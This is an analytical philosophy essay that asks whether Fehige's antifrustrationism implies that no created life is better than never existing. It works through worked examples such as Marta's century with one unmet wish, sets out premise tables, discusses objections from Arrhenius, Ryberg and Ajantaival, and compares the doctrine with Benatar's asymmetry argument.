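# Does antifrustrationism imply that no created life is ever a net gain?

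## What antifrustrationism says, and what "net gain" can mean

Antifrustrationism is the view in value theory that, other things equal, a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference, while a frustrated preference is worse than none. It seems to follow that a long, rich life with one small unmet wish is worse than no life.

The German philosopher Christoph Fehige named the doctrine in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998). He assumes that the value of a world depends solely on the preferences in it and on their satisfaction and frustration. Beauty or knowledge would then add to a world's value only so far as somebody wants them. On that assumption, he argues that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as the absence of that preference. *Antifrustrationism*, a short note from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which researches how to prevent future suffering, quotes him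 as writing: "We don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences."

Antifrustrationism is a theory of value, and it takes a further step to reach a theory of duty. Fehige argues for the doctrine first and only then starts to turn it into moral principles. Someone could agree with him that a certain life is worse than no life and still think it is permissible to have children, perhaps because she thinks the decision belongs to the parents. So antifrustrationism alone does not establish antinatalism, the view that it is wrong to have children.

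Fehige's starting assumption belongs to a wider outlook that Fehige and Wessels (1998) call preferentialism in *Preferences*, the volume that contains his paper. A preferentialist holds that people act rationally when they do what they expect will best satisfy their own preferences, and morally when they do what will best satisfy everybody's. If Popeye likes spinach and Mary does not, then, other things equal, giving some to Popeye would make the world a little better, while giving some to Mary would not. Preferentialists agree about these cases, which involve preferences people already have, but Fehige and Wessels acknowledge that they disagree about whether there is any point in creating a merely possible preference and then satisfying it. Antifrustrationism is one answer to that question. Drafts of the volume's papers had circulated since 1992, and the Center on Long-Term Risk lists three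 critiques of antifrustrationism from 1996, two years before Fehige's paper was published.

### Preference, frustration and strength

Suppose Ana wants to keep the house she grew up in. Her preference is satisfied if she keeps it and frustrated if she loses it, whatever she feels. If the house burns down one night while she is at sea and can't be reached, her preference is frustrated that night, even though she sleeps soundly and wakes in a good mood. Frustration in this sense is different from disappointment, so antifrustrationism differs from the view that only suffering is bad.

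Ana would also like to see a comet, though much less than she wants the house. How we measure the difference depends on which theory of wanting we use. Fehige and Wessels describe one family of theories on which wanting something is, roughly, feeling happy or full of yearning at the thought of it, so a stronger desire can be a stronger yearning. On another, wanting something is being disposed to try to get it, and a stronger desire can be a readiness to give up more for it.

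A theory must also specify which preferences count. Fehige and Wessels report that preferentialist moralities typically count only intrinsic preferences, which are for things wanted for their own sake. Suppose Ana wants new boots only so that she can walk the length of a coastal path. If she never gets them but walks the path in a borrowed pair, the lack of new boots does not count against her life on such a view. A second distinction is harder to apply. A person with two job offers may want each job, other things equal, but prefer one all things considered. Turning down the other job leaves her with a frustrated preference if the theory counts the first kind of preference, but not if it counts only the second.

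How preferences are counted matters more for antifrustrationism than for most theories, because so much depends on whether a life contains even one frustrated preference. Fehige and Wessels complain about critics who refute preferentialism by choosing whatever concept of preference makes it look silly. They think it is equally unfair for preferentialists to leave the concept undefined.

### The value of a life

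Suppose that a life contains preferences numbered from 1 to *n*. Write *s* for the strength of a preference, always a positive number, and *f* for its degree of frustration, which runs from 0 (the holder gets all of what she wanted) to 1 (she gets none of it). A natural antifrustrationist formula for the value of the life is then

V = −(s₁f₁ + s₂f₂ + … + sₙfₙ), or more briefly V = −Σ sᵢfᵢ.

A satisfied preference has *f* = 0 and contributes nothing, the same as an absent preference. A frustrated preference contributes a negative amount, and the more its holder cared about it, the larger that amount is.

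The formula goes beyond the doctrine by specifying how to combine many preferences into one total. Fehige's comparison leaves this open, since it concerns a single preference with everything else held fixed. In *Trivially Satisfied Desires*, Hemmerich (2023) argues that any theory on which well-being consists in getting what one wants needs an aggregation principle, and he reconstructs four that such theories could adopt. Simple addition is the obvious candidate, but an antifrustrationist could also square each term before adding, so that one deep frustration outweighs many shallow ones. She could not take an average, because adding a satisfied preference to a life that already contains a frustrated one would raise the average and so count as an improvement, which she denies.

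The main rival to antifrustrationism is the symmetric view, on which satisfied preferences add value just as frustrated ones subtract it. A fully satisfied preference of strength *s* contributes +*s*, a fully frustrated one contributes −*s*, and one frustrated to degree *f* contributes *s*(1 − 2*f*). Suppose Ana wants to keep her house, walk the whole of a path, and see a comet. She keeps the house, walks two thirds of the path before an injury stops her, and misses the comet because of cloud.

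| Ana's preference | Strength | Degree of frustration | Antifrustrationism | Symmetric view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To keep the house | 6 | 0 | 0 | +6 |
| To walk the whole path | 3 | 1/3 | −1 | +1 |
| To see the comet | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 10 | | −2 | +6 |

The two views give different totals but agree in most choices. The symmetric total always equals the combined strength of the preferences plus twice the antifrustrationist total (here 10 − 4 = 6). As long as Ana's preferences stay the same, the 10 stays fixed, so any change that improves her life on one view improves it on the other. On both views, a clear sky on the night of the comet would be better for her, and if she could have only the house or the comet, the house would be better.

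The views can rank outcomes differently when a choice changes which preferences exist. If Ana lost her wish to walk the path, the antifrustrationist total would rise from −2 to −1, because that wish was partly frustrated. The symmetric total would fall from 6 to 5, because the wish contributed 1 on balance. If she acquired a new wish of strength 4 and satisfied it completely, the symmetric total would rise by 4 and the antifrustrationist total would not change. Creating a person is the extreme case, since it brings a whole set of preferences into existence at once.

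The case of Mary, who does not like spinach, shows why someone might prefer the column with the minus signs. Suppose a neighbour slips her a drug that makes her crave spinach, then serves her a large bowl of it. She gets what she wants, but it is hard to see how he has done her a favour, since before the drug she lacked nothing that spinach could supply. On the symmetric view, he has improved her life by the full strength of the craving. He could keep improving it with a daily dose, even if the spinach took up time and money she had wanted for something else, as long as the cravings were strong enough. This result is especially awkward for preferentialists because, as Fehige and Wessels observe, respect for people's own wishes typically draws them to the position. Antifrustrationists explain the case by saying that a preference gives others a reason to satisfy it once somebody has it, but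 gives nobody a reason to create it.

The wish in the example comes from a drug, which makes it a standard case of what Fehige and Wessels call preferences with a fishy history. Many preferentialists discount such preferences anyway, so a defender of the symmetric view can attribute the example's force to the drug. She can also offer a more ordinary case, in which a man of forty takes up the cello, comes to love it and plays it well. It would be strange to tell him that his life is no better for it. An antifrustrationist has to reply that the new wish served older ones, say for company or for something absorbing to do, and that other things were therefore not equal. The reply is plausible for the cellist, but it makes the doctrine hard to test on living people. They nearly always have some older wish that a new one might serve, while someone who does not yet exist has none.

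### Three readings of "net gain"

The question of whether a created life can be a net gain has at least three meanings, and answering it in one sense doesn't necessarily settle it in the others.

A life may be a gain for the person who lives it, in the sense that it is better for her than never existing. This comparison requires two things that Fehige's doctrine about worlds does not supply by itself. The first is a value for never existing. Zero is the natural choice, since somebody who never exists has no preferences and the sum is empty, but it is contestable because there is nobody for whom the zero holds. The second is a rule for deciding which of a person's preferences bear on her own good. The philosophers Greaves and Lederman report a standard objection to simple preference theories of well-being, which is that some preferences, such as those that lead a person to give to charity,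 are for things that do not intuitively make her own life go better. If Ana wants strangers in another country to have enough to eat, a famine there frustrates her preference and so makes the world worse by Fehige's measure, but it is much less clear whether it makes her life worse for her.

A life may instead be a gain for the world. This reading counts everyone's preferences, including those of the parents, the neighbours and people not yet born, as well as the child's. A new person may relieve other people's frustrations, such as those of a couple who long for a child, or cause new ones, so a life's value for the world can differ from its value for the child. This reading is the closest to Fehige's own question.

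On a third reading, to call a prospective life a net gain is to claim that there is a reason to create it. Frick's doctoral dissertation, *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, defends the Procreation Asymmetry. According to it, if a child's life would predictably be too bad to be worth living, that is a strong moral reason against having the child, but if the life would predictably be good, that alone gives nobody a moral reason to have the child. Someone who accepts this can still say that a good life benefits the person who has it, while denying that the prospect of this benefit gives anybody a reason to create the person. Frick thinks philosophers have failed to make sense of the asymmetry, and of a related puzzle about choices that determine who will exist, because they tacitly assume a teleological conception of well-being, roughly that well-being is a thing to promote. His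 argument therefore relies on a theory of reasons, whereas Fehige's relies on a theory of value. A reader who is convinced only that nobody has a duty to produce happy people can accept Frick's view without accepting that Ana's life has a total of −2.

Antifrustrationism is most startling on the first reading, and there it seems to support two claims. The no-gain claim is that no created life is better than nonexistence for the one who lives it. The net-loss claim is that every created life with at least one frustrated preference is worse than nonexistence for the one who lives it. (David Benatar, the best-known contemporary antinatalist, reaches a conclusion much like the second from an asymmetry between pleasure and pain.)

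The net-loss claim is much stronger than the no-gain claim. The no-gain claim only rules out a life being better than never existing. It allows that some lives are exactly as good as nonexistence, and that others can't be compared with it and so are neither better, worse, nor equal. The net-loss claim rules out both possibilities for every life that contains a frustrated preference. It exempts only lives in which every preference is satisfied, and few people, if any, have such a life. The net-loss claim also takes less to refute. A critic needs only one life that contains a frustrated preference and is not worse than never existing, whereas refuting the no-gain claim requires a life that is better than never existing for the person who lives it.

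## A hundred-year life with one unmet desire

Marta lives to be a hundred. She has 1,000 desires of strength 10, such as to be a nurse, to speak Portuguese, and to grow old with her husband, and she fulfills them all. She also has one desire of strength 1, to see a kingfisher in the wild, but she never sees one.

Each of the thousand satisfied desires has a degree of frustration of 0, and the wish to see a kingfisher has a degree of 1. The antifrustrationist formula therefore gives

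V = −(10×0 + 10×0 + … + 10×0 + 1×1) = −1.

Marta's total would have been 0 if she had seen a kingfisher or had never cared about birds. No life can score higher than 0, because no desire can add to the total. If never existing also counts as 0, the best possible life is exactly as good as never existing, and Marta's life is worse. On the symmetric view, her life scores 10,000 − 1 = 9,999.

The thousand satisfied desires don't affect the value of Marta's hundred-year life, which is −1. A creature that lived for one afternoon, wanted one thing with strength 1 and failed to get it would have a life of the same value.

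A whim about a bird may not be the kind of preference that counts. *Minimalist views of wellbeing* (Ajantaival 2023) reports Fehige's view that people need not be aware of their preferences, and that what counts is the attitude they would have towards a thing if they fully represented it. If Marta fully imagined a small blue bird on a post and didn't care about it, her wish wouldn't count and her life would score 0. But this test can also add preferences she never noticed, and some of those may be frustrated. Suppose, then, that her wish about the kingfisher passes the test and is her only frustrated preference.

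### From the doctrine to the verdict

Antifrustrationism supplies two premises, one about satisfied preferences and one about frustrated ones. The verdict on Marta requires three more, which we can identify by considering her desires one at a time.

Antifrustrationism holds that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as an absent one. So if we remove Marta's desire to speak Portuguese, along with its satisfaction, her life is as good as before. The same is true if we remove her other 999 satisfied desires, which leaves only the frustrated one. Removing that one makes her life better and leaves it with no desires. If only preferences matter, a life with no desires is neither good nor bad. If never existing can be compared with a life and counts as zero, it is exactly as good as this empty life, and therefore better than Marta's actual life.

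The argument plainly relies on two of the extra premises, that only preferences matter and that nonexistence can be compared with a life and counts as zero. Less obviously, it also assumes that satisfactions cannot cancel frustrations within a life. It removes a thousand satisfied desires from a life that already contains a frustration, and it treats each removal as making no difference. Someone could agree that a satisfied desire adds nothing to a life free of frustration and still think that it can make up for a frustration elsewhere. She might subtract the strength of the frustrated desires from the strength of the satisfied ones and count any positive result as 0, in which case Marta's life would come to 0.

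That rule implies that missing the kingfisher does Marta no harm, even though a frustrated preference is supposed to be worse than none under antifrustrationism. If both premises of antifrustrationism hold in every life, whatever else it contains, they already imply that satisfactions cannot cancel frustrations. This is a separate assumption only for someone who limits the doctrine to lives that are otherwise free of frustration.

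The distinction between having no value and being unable to compensate is old. Schopenhauer argued that it would be better if the world did not exist, because no goods can ever compensate for the mere existence of evil. According to Bather Woods, in *The Standard Interpretation of Schopenhauer’s Compensation Argument for Pessimism*, interpreters usually take this to rest on Schopenhauer's thesis that all goods are merely the negation of evils. But someone could accept that goods never compensate for evils without accepting that they are merely the negation of evils. She would think satisfied desires make a life better but can never make up for a frustrated one. She would then rank Marta's life below nonexistence, but would rank the same life above nonexistence if Marta had also seen the kingfisher.

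The table sets out what happens to the two claims about created lives when someone gives up one premise and keeps the rest.

| Premise given up | What replaces it | Marta's life compared with never existing | No-gain claim | Net-loss claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | Worse (−1) | Holds | Holds |
| A satisfied preference equals an absent one | It adds its full strength | Better (9,999) | Fails | Fails |
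| A frustrated preference is worse than an absent one | The two are equally good | Equal (0) | Holds | Fails |
| Satisfactions cannot cancel frustrations | They can, but the total never exceeds 0 | Equal (0) | Holds | Fails |
| Nonexistence is comparable and counts as zero | No comparison is possible | Not better, worse or equal | Holds | Fails |
| Nothing but preferences matters | Friendship and knowledge add 50 | Better (49) | Fails | Fails |

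The net-loss claim needs all five premises. The no-gain claim is harder to refute, and anyone who rejects it has to find something that raises a life's value above zero. Satisfied desires are the obvious candidate. If a woman plants tulips and wants them to survive the winter, her life plausibly goes better when they do, in proportion to how much she wanted it. *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires* presents this as an instance of its Satisfaction Thesis.

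Marta's case requires much less than that. If a satisfied desire adds only a fraction *k* of its strength, her life comes to 10,000*k* − 1, which is positive whenever *k* exceeds one ten-thousandth. Even if a frustration mattered a thousand times as much as a satisfaction of equal strength, her life would come to +9. The antifrustrationist verdict therefore comes from giving satisfaction no weight, rather than from taking frustration very seriously.

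Fehige sets out to compare worlds, and the premise about nonexistence is easier to defend for worlds than for Marta. Some philosophers deny that existing and never existing are comparable for the person concerned. If they are right, no life is a gain or a loss for the person who lives it, and even someone who thinks satisfied desires add value would have to agree.

The premise that only preferences matter is also contested. Fehige and Wessels, who hold it, acknowledge in the preface to *Preferences* that some people now regard it as unsound and old-fashioned. A pluralist, who thinks that several kinds of thing make a life good, might hold that Marta's sixty-year friendship with a neighbour and her knowledge of Portuguese are good for her in their own right. If they add 50, her life comes to 49. The pluralist can still accept antifrustrationism in full, since she can say that, with the friendship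 held fixed, Marta's wanting it adds nothing further. Antifrustrationism compares preferences with other things equal, so it implies nothing about the value of those other things. On its own, it therefore implies neither the no-gain claim nor the net-loss claim.

She cannot consistently add that friendship is good only for people who want it. If that were so, Marta's life would lose 50 if she stopped wanting the friendship while it went on exactly as before. A satisfied preference would then be better than an absent one, which antifrustrationism denies.

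Not every pluralist reaches a positive total, either. Objective-list theories hold that certain things are good for people whether or not they want them, and Ajantaival describes versions that treat each good as the absence of something bad. On these versions, a lack of autonomy puts a life below the neutral level, and full autonomy only brings it back to neutral. Marta could have every good on such a list and still be at −1. Ajantaival also mentions philosophers who think pleasure is valuable but deny that it can compensate for suffering. If it can't compensate for frustration either, a lifetime of pleasure doesn't make up for the missed kingfisher. Pluralism makes Marta's life a gain only if the other goods are more than the absence of bads and can outweigh a frustration.

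### A perfect year and a near-perfect century

Critics have mostly attacked Fehige's view for its implications, but one of those implications is attractive. Derek Parfit noticed that many theories imply that an enormous population with lives barely worth living is better than ten billion people with excellent lives, a result he called the Repugnant Conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Repugnant Conclusion* lists Fehige's theory among the ways to avoid it.

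Suppose ten billion people each have Marta's desires and also get to see a kingfisher. On the symmetric view, each life is worth 10,001, so a little over a hundred trillion lives worth +1 would be better in total. A life worth +1 on that view might contain 100 units of satisfied desire and 99 of frustrated desire. The antifrustrationist values that life at −99 and the ten billion lives at 0 in total, so she thinks no number of such +1 lives could be as good as the ten billion.

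If all ten billion miss the kingfisher, however, their total falls to −10 billion and an empty world is better. The entry describes this as a strong version of the Reversed Repugnant Conclusion, since a population with a very high quality of life can be worse than no population. The critiques listed by the Center on Long-Term Risk include Sven Danielsson's *Between the Repugnant and the Gloomy?* (1996).

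In *Is the Repugnant Conclusion Repugnant?* (1996), Jesper Ryberg objects that it is very hard to believe that no life could be worth living. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites the same paper for the idea that a life barely worth living may not differ much from a normal privileged one, so he seems to place ordinary lives only a little above zero. His objection therefore doesn't depend on ordinary lives being very good, only on some possible life being above zero.

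Part of the shock comes from the phrase "worth living". An antifrustrationist can agree that Marta's life was worth continuing, because dying earlier would have frustrated many of her desires. Ajantaival adds that a life can be worth living for its effects on others. The antifrustrationist denies only that Marta's life was worth starting for her own sake. This is still a strong claim, and Ryberg's objection still applies to it.

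Arrhenius (2000), in *Future Generations*, leaves nonexistence out of the matter and compares one life with another. On Fehige's theory, he points out, one year with every preference satisfied has the same welfare as a completely fulfilled life of a hundred years. It has higher welfare than a hundred years with all preferences satisfied except one. Give the one-year life ten desires of strength 10, all satisfied. The year then scores 0, the perfect century scores 0, and Marta scores −1. On the symmetric view the figures are 100, 10,001 and 9,999. (Arrhenius and Ryberg are two of the three authors of the encyclopedia entry that reports these objections, so its choice of which implications to stress is not a neutral one.)

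These comparisons are harder to evade than the one between Marta's life and nonexistence. Each is between two lives that are lived, so the claim that existing and never existing are incomparable doesn't apply.

An antifrustrationist can reply that we misjudge the short life because we picture somebody who still has things they want to do. A person who dies wanting to see another spring has a frustrated preference, perhaps a very strong one. Ajantaival notes that views like Fehige's can explain in this way why a premature death leaves a person worse off. The short life scores 0 only if the person wants nothing that death prevents, which is true of hardly any human being.

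The reply makes the example much less horrifying, but the critic can change it to compare two creatures that never think about the future. Each wants only things it can get that day, and always gets them. One lives for a year and the other for a hundred. The second still seems to have had the better life, but the antifrustrationist has to deny that it did.

The philosopher Clark Wolf has a theory that could help repair antifrustrationism, and Knutsson (2024) commends it as perhaps the most accurate academic work in population ethics. Wolf ranks outcomes first by how much misery they contain, and other principles can then break ties. An antifrustrationist could likewise rank lives first by their frustration and use satisfied desires to break ties. The perfect century would then rank above the perfect year. It would presumably also rank above nonexistence, which contains no frustration either,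 so the no-gain claim would be false. The repair would not help Marta, whose century would still rank below the perfect year because of her unmet desire involving the kingfisher.

### The barrel and the ledger

Fehige anticipates the objection that a tiny frustration can't turn a decidedly good thing into a bad one. In a passage that Knutsson quotes, he agrees that this would be surprising, but he thinks the existence of a person with all her preferences satisfied is neutral to begin with. One frustration is therefore "one tiny departure from neutrality towards badness". He compares the satisfied person's existence to a barrel filled to the rim with water, where removing a glass leaves the barrel only one glass short of full.

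Under antifrustrationism, Marta's life is worse than never existing by only 1 unit, so "worse than never existing" need not mean wretched. A life with 5,000 units of frustrated desire would be worse by 5,000. The symmetric view also places Marta just short of the best version of her life, at 9,999 against 10,001. Both views therefore imply that she came close to having everything she wanted, but antifrustrationism gives never existing the same value as the best version of her life, while the symmetric view puts it 10,001 units lower.

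The barrel analogy doesn't help answer that question. Ryberg could accept everything Fehige says about removing a glass and still doubt that a full barrel is merely neutral. The analogy also fits nonexistence badly, because there is no barrel to be full. Fehige needs the claim that no water is missing from a barrel that doesn't exist. That is true, but there is also no water, and anyone who thinks water is good to have will count that too. The analogy illustrates the premise that a satisfied preference equals an absent one, but it cannot support it.

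In 1980, Peter Singer instead described a moral ledger in which creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit and satisfying the preference merely cancels it. *Minimalist extended very repugnant conclusions are the least repugnant* (Ajantaival, 2022) quotes him alongside Fehige. Marta's desires would enter 10,001 debits. By the end of her life, she has cancelled 10,000 and one remains.

On the ledger, learning Portuguese is worth 10 to Marta once she wants to speak it, so an antifrustrationist need not tell her that her efforts were pointless. The bare total of −1 obscures this. The ledger's weak spot is its opening entry, which treats a new desire as a debt. Thirst is a lot like a debt, but wanting to learn a language often isn't, and Marta might say that the wanting was half the pleasure. The antifrustrationist can trace that pleasure to an older wish, as with the cellist. If there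 was no older wish, the antifrustrationist must either say that the pleasure did Marta no good or admit that something other than preferences matters.

Knutsson rejects some of the conditions that critics expect a theory to meet. Arrhenius has proved several theorems showing that no theory of population can meet a certain set of plausible conditions. Most of these theorems assume that raising the welfare of people who are already well off can counterbalance somebody else's negative welfare. Knutsson thinks such trades would be immoral, so he counts it in a theory's favour if it forbids them. Other philosophers object to theories which imply that the best possible population size is zero, but Knutsson believes this implication is correct and thinks the dispute mostly reflects different starting judgements.

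Marta's case involves no such trade, because the woman who missed the kingfisher is the same woman who had the long marriage. One can refuse to let one person's happiness excuse another's misery and still think that Marta's thousand satisfactions make up for her single frustration. For his argument to cover her case, Knutsson needs his further claim that there is no such thing as positive welfare, and he says that he does not aim to argue in the essay for the views he favours. His point about starting judgements also applies to both sides. Antifrustrationists have themselves relied on intuitions, such as the one about Mary's craving for spinach, so they can't dismiss a rival intuition merely because it is one.

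Ajantaival argues that if enough goods could always offset the bads within a single life, a life with long periods of unbearable agony could be better than a completely untroubled one. Suppose Marta still had her thousand satisfied desires but also endured years of torture that she desperately wanted to end, bringing the combined strength of her frustrated desires to 9,800. On the symmetric view, her life would still be worth +200, twice as much as the perfect year. That is at least as hard to accept as anything in Arrhenius's comparisons.

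It is a good reason to doubt that satisfactions can offset any amount of frustration, however large, but the net-loss claim requires the much more extreme view that nothing can offset even the slightest frustration. Ajantaival himself reports that many people think no good could counterbalance suffering on the level of torture. They can also believe that a long and happy marriage counterbalances a missed kingfisher.

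Ajantaival acknowledges that adding up welfare across many lives produces awkward results for both camps. A billion people like Marta have a total of −1 billion. Suppose a change would half satisfy each person's wish, for example by giving them a distant glimpse of what may be a kingfisher. The total would rise by 500 million. An antifrustrationist who simply adds would favour the change even if it also created a thousand people with lives at −100,000 each. Ajantaival replies that views that let goods offset bads have similar implications, and also allow the creation of terrible lives merely to make blissful people more blissful. He concludes that views like Fehige's are less repugnant. But even if the symmetric view fares worse, it does not follow that the right weight for satisfaction is zero.

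Ajantaival also argues from introspection that many of us find no experience that is a true opposite of suffering, and that what feels like a plus may be relief from discomfort or boredom. This is better evidence for theories about experience than for a theory about preferences. Lukas Gloor's tranquilism, for example, holds that a person is well off to the degree that she is free from cravings to change her present experience. If the missing kingfisher never gave Marta such a craving, tranquilism would count her life as flawless in that respect. Antifrustrationism counts the unmet desire against her life whether or not it troubled her, and we can't learn from how satisfaction feels what it is worth to have a preference satisfied without knowing it.

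### Sealed-off lives

Readers who find it absurd that Marta's life is worse than no life may be thinking of the patients she helped as a nurse. Ajantaival suspects that this happens often, because phrases such as "flourishing" and "full of love and accomplishment" bring to mind people who do a great deal for others. An antifrustrationist can still say that Marta made the world better, if she relieved enough frustrations that would have existed without her.

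To filter out such effects, Ajantaival proposes imagining lives that are causally isolated forever, such as happy lives inside a closed simulation. He also asks us to suppose that nobody will learn which outcome we favoured and that we will forget having chosen. Under those conditions, he maintains, leaving the happy lives uncreated is not repugnant.

The test has some force, because it is not obvious that anything has gone wrong if a sealed world that nobody will ever visit stays empty. But the test removes more than benefits to other people. Alone in her sealed world, Marta has no husband or neighbours, and if a simulation supplies them, she is deceived about the things she cares about most. People who think that real friendship is good for the person who has it will lower their estimate of her life for that reason, not because they had been counting its benefits to others. A fairer test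 would seal off an island with a few hundred inhabitants, who could keep their friendships but help only one another.

Ajantaival also designed the test for the choice between creating a life and not creating it. If we seal off both of Arrhenius's lives, the perfect year and the perfect century, the century still looks like the better one to have had.

Antifrustrationists have another explanation for what we feel about Marta. Everyone who considers her life already has desires, and satisfaction is worth a great deal to someone with desires. If she had never existed, she would not have wanted her marriage, and nobody would have been deprived of it. But when we imagine this, we tend to imagine her losing the marriage, as we might lose ours. Similarly, we may attribute our own wish for more time to the creature that lives for a year.

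This is a plausible account of how we could go wrong, but it applies to frustration as well. We regret the missed kingfisher because we imagine wanting to see one. If Marta had never existed, nobody would have enjoyed being spared that disappointment, just as nobody would have missed the marriage. The antifrustrationist needs a reason to count the absence of the disappointment in favour of nonexistence but not the absence of the marriage against it. Benatar offers such a reason for pleasure and pain, but the observation that we all have desires is not such a reason.

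Some of the critics' intuitions survive scrutiny better than others. If Marta's case seems absurd because a trifle appears to have ruined her life, the barrel is a sufficient answer. If it seems absurd because the world would have been worse without her, her effect on her patients may explain much of that. The judgement that a hundred good years are better to have had than one is much harder to explain away. It persists even when the lives affect no one else and neither creature wants to live longer, and it involves no comparison with nonexistence. Anyone who accepts it and thinks the perfect year is no worse than never existing has to give up the no-gain claim.

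She need not give up antifrustrationism. A century of satisfied desires normally contains a century of company, interest and enjoyment, and a pluralist can attribute the difference in value to these goods while agreeing with Fehige that the satisfied preferences add nothing. To refute his doctrine, a critic would need to compare two lives that differ only in how many satisfied preferences they contain. Such lives are hard to imagine, and it is even harder to have a firm opinion about which is better.

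## Benatar's life with a single pinprick

Tomas enjoys a hundred years of bliss, interrupted once when he pricks his finger on a pin. The view of David Benatar, a philosopher at the University of Cape Town, implies that it would have been better for Tomas never to have existed. This conclusion resembles the one about Marta, but Benatar reaches it without denying that good things are good for the people who have them.

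In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm and that procreation is always wrong. His best-known argument that existence is a harm does not depend on how much harm a life contains. Skott Brill remarks in *Sick and Healthy* (2012) that the argument seems to make existence a net harm even if the only bad thing in a life were a "single pin-prick".

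The argument starts from four claims, which Benatar, in *Every Conceivable Harm*, a 2012 reply to his critics, restates roughly as follows:

1. Pain is bad when it occurs.
2. Pleasure is good when it occurs.
3. If pain does not occur, that is good, whether or not anyone is there to benefit.
4. If pleasure does not occur, that is not bad unless somebody is deprived of it.

Benatar uses pleasure and pain only as examples, and means the claims to hold for benefits and harms in general. Applying the claims to Tomas gives a table with two rows and two columns.

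| | Tomas exists | Tomas never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | (1) Present: bad | (3) Absent: good |
| Pleasure | (2) Present: good | (4) Absent: not bad |

Benatar reaches his verdict by comparing the table's columns one row at a time. In the row for pain, never existing has an advantage, because the absence of the pinprick is better than its presence. In the row for pleasure, Benatar denies that existing has any advantage, though most people would expect an enormous one. He argues that although the bliss is good for Tomas, its absence would have been no worse if Tomas had never existed, because nobody would have missed it. Never existing is therefore better in one row and worse in neither, so it is better overall. Doubling the bliss would make no difference, because no amount of pleasure gives existing an advantage in the second row.

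The words "good" and "not bad" in the right-hand column are comparative. Benatar agrees that absent pain and absent pleasure are both neutral in themselves. He calls absent pain good because it is better than the pain Tomas would have felt, and absent pleasure not bad because it is no worse than the pleasure Tomas would have felt. He also refuses to put a zero in the fourth cell. If Tomas's pleasure had a positive value and its absence had a value of zero, existing would have an advantage in that row.

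Tomas does not exist in one of the two columns, so it is puzzling how that column could be better *for him*. In *Nothing Personal*, Smyth quotes Benatar's explanation that the phrase is shorthand for judging which of two possible worlds is better with reference to the interests of the person who exists in only one of them. Smyth objects that this is still a judgement about worlds. A world that contains a red ball is redder than a world without it, but the ball itself is no redder as a result. Fehige asked about the value of worlds to begin with, so the objection affects him only when somebody uses antifrustrationism to show that Marta herself would have been better off never existing.

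### Four judgements about having children

Benatar has to justify counting absent pain in favour of never existing without counting absent pleasure against it. He replies that his asymmetry is the best explanation of four judgements that most people already accept:

- We have a duty not to create people who would lead miserable lives, but no duty to create people who would lead happy ones.
- It is strange to have a child for the sake of the benefits to that child, but not strange to avoid having one because it would suffer.
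- We can regret having created a suffering child for that child's sake, but we cannot regret for a happy child's sake that we never created it.
- We are rightly sad about people suffering in distant places, but we need not grieve for the happy people who are missing from an uninhabited island.

David Spurrett denies that people widely accept the judgement about duties, because many religious believers and nationalists think they ought to have children. Benatar replies that they want children for the sake of God or the nation, whereas the duty in question is owed to the child. That seems right, but it leaves open how strongly the four judgements support his view.

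In *Every Conceivable Harm*, Benatar defends the asymmetry without drawing on Fehige's doctrine, but an antifrustrationist could cite the same judgements as evidence. On her view, a miserable child's many frustrated preferences are a reason not to create it, while a happy child's satisfied preferences would add nothing. The judgements therefore don't support Benatar's view over Fehige's. They are evidence against the symmetric view, unless its defenders can explain them without appealing to value, as Frick tries to do with his theory of reasons.

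### Sick and Healthy

Benatar illustrates the row for pleasure with two people. Sick sometimes falls ill but has the capacity to recover quickly. Healthy lacks that capacity but never falls ill. The capacity is good for Sick, but its absence is not bad for Healthy, who never needs it. Sick therefore has no advantage over Healthy in this respect, and he has the disadvantage of falling ill. Benatar thinks Tomas's pleasure is likewise good for him but gives existence no advantage over never existing.

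Brill finds the analogy unsuitable. Quick recovery is an instrumental good, valuable because it shortens illness, whereas pleasure is good in itself. A reader can therefore agree that Healthy has no use for quick recovery and still think that a world without pleasure lacks something worth having.

Benatar replies that the analogy only illustrates an asymmetry he has argued for separately. He says he chose an instrumental good because the example needs a good whose absence deprives nobody, and an existing person who lacks something good in itself, such as pleasure, is deprived.

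He then says that "pleasure is intrinsically good" could mean either that it is good for sentient beings to have pleasure or that it is good for there to be sentient beings who have it. To show that the second idea is odd, he invents shmersons, creatures who would get great pleasure from putting their fingers in their ears if they existed. Hardly anybody thinks the universe is worse for lacking that pleasure. But the example is partly comic because the pleasure seems silly. If we imagine creatures who would love one another and compose music, the claim that nothing of value is missing becomes a little harder to accept, though many people would still accept it.

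The analogy suits Fehige better than Benatar. Quick recovery is good for Sick because it removes something bad, and on Singer's ledger satisfying a desire is good for the same reason. Antifrustrationists can therefore accept Brill's point about instrumental goods. Their difficulty is persuading anyone that satisfaction is like a cure. Benatar, by contrast, accepts that pleasure is more than a cure, and he has to treat it like one only when the alternative is never existing.

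### Where Benatar and Fehige disagree

Benatar counts pleasures and pains, while Fehige counts preferences, so they can disagree about which lives have a flaw. If Tomas had no preference about the pinprick, Benatar would count it against his life but Fehige would not. Fehige would count an unfelt frustration, such as the loss of Ana's house while she slept at sea, against her life, but Benatar would need some further reason to call it a harm.

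| | Fehige | Benatar |
|---|---|---|
| What counts | Preferences and whether they are satisfied | Pleasure and pain, as examples of benefit and harm |
| Are the goods in a life good for the person living it? | Satisfying a desire she already has spares her a frustration, but having a satisfied desire is no better than not having it | Yes, and missing them is bad for her |
| Where the asymmetry enters | In the value of a satisfied preference, within a life as well as outside it | In the comparison between existing and never existing |
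| A flawless life | Exactly as good as never existing | No harm, but no gain over never existing |
| Size of the loss from one small flaw | The strength of the frustrated preference | Left open by the asymmetry |

Both views support the no-gain claim. In *Benatar and Beyond*, Draper (2023) explains that on Benatar's view a life with nothing bad in it does not harm whoever lives it, so the case needs the pinprick. Without it, neither row of the table would favour never existing.

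Benatar's position is attractive because, unlike an antifrustrationist, he can say that a perfect century is far better for a person than a perfect year. On his view, losing the other ninety-nine years of pleasure would deprive someone who exists.

This advantage comes with a problem. Suppose Tomas could instead have had a single blissful year with no pinprick. If ninety-nine more years of bliss make up for a pricked finger, his actual century is better for him than that year. Since Benatar holds that never existing is better than the century, never existing should also be better than the year, even though the year contains no pain for him to avoid.

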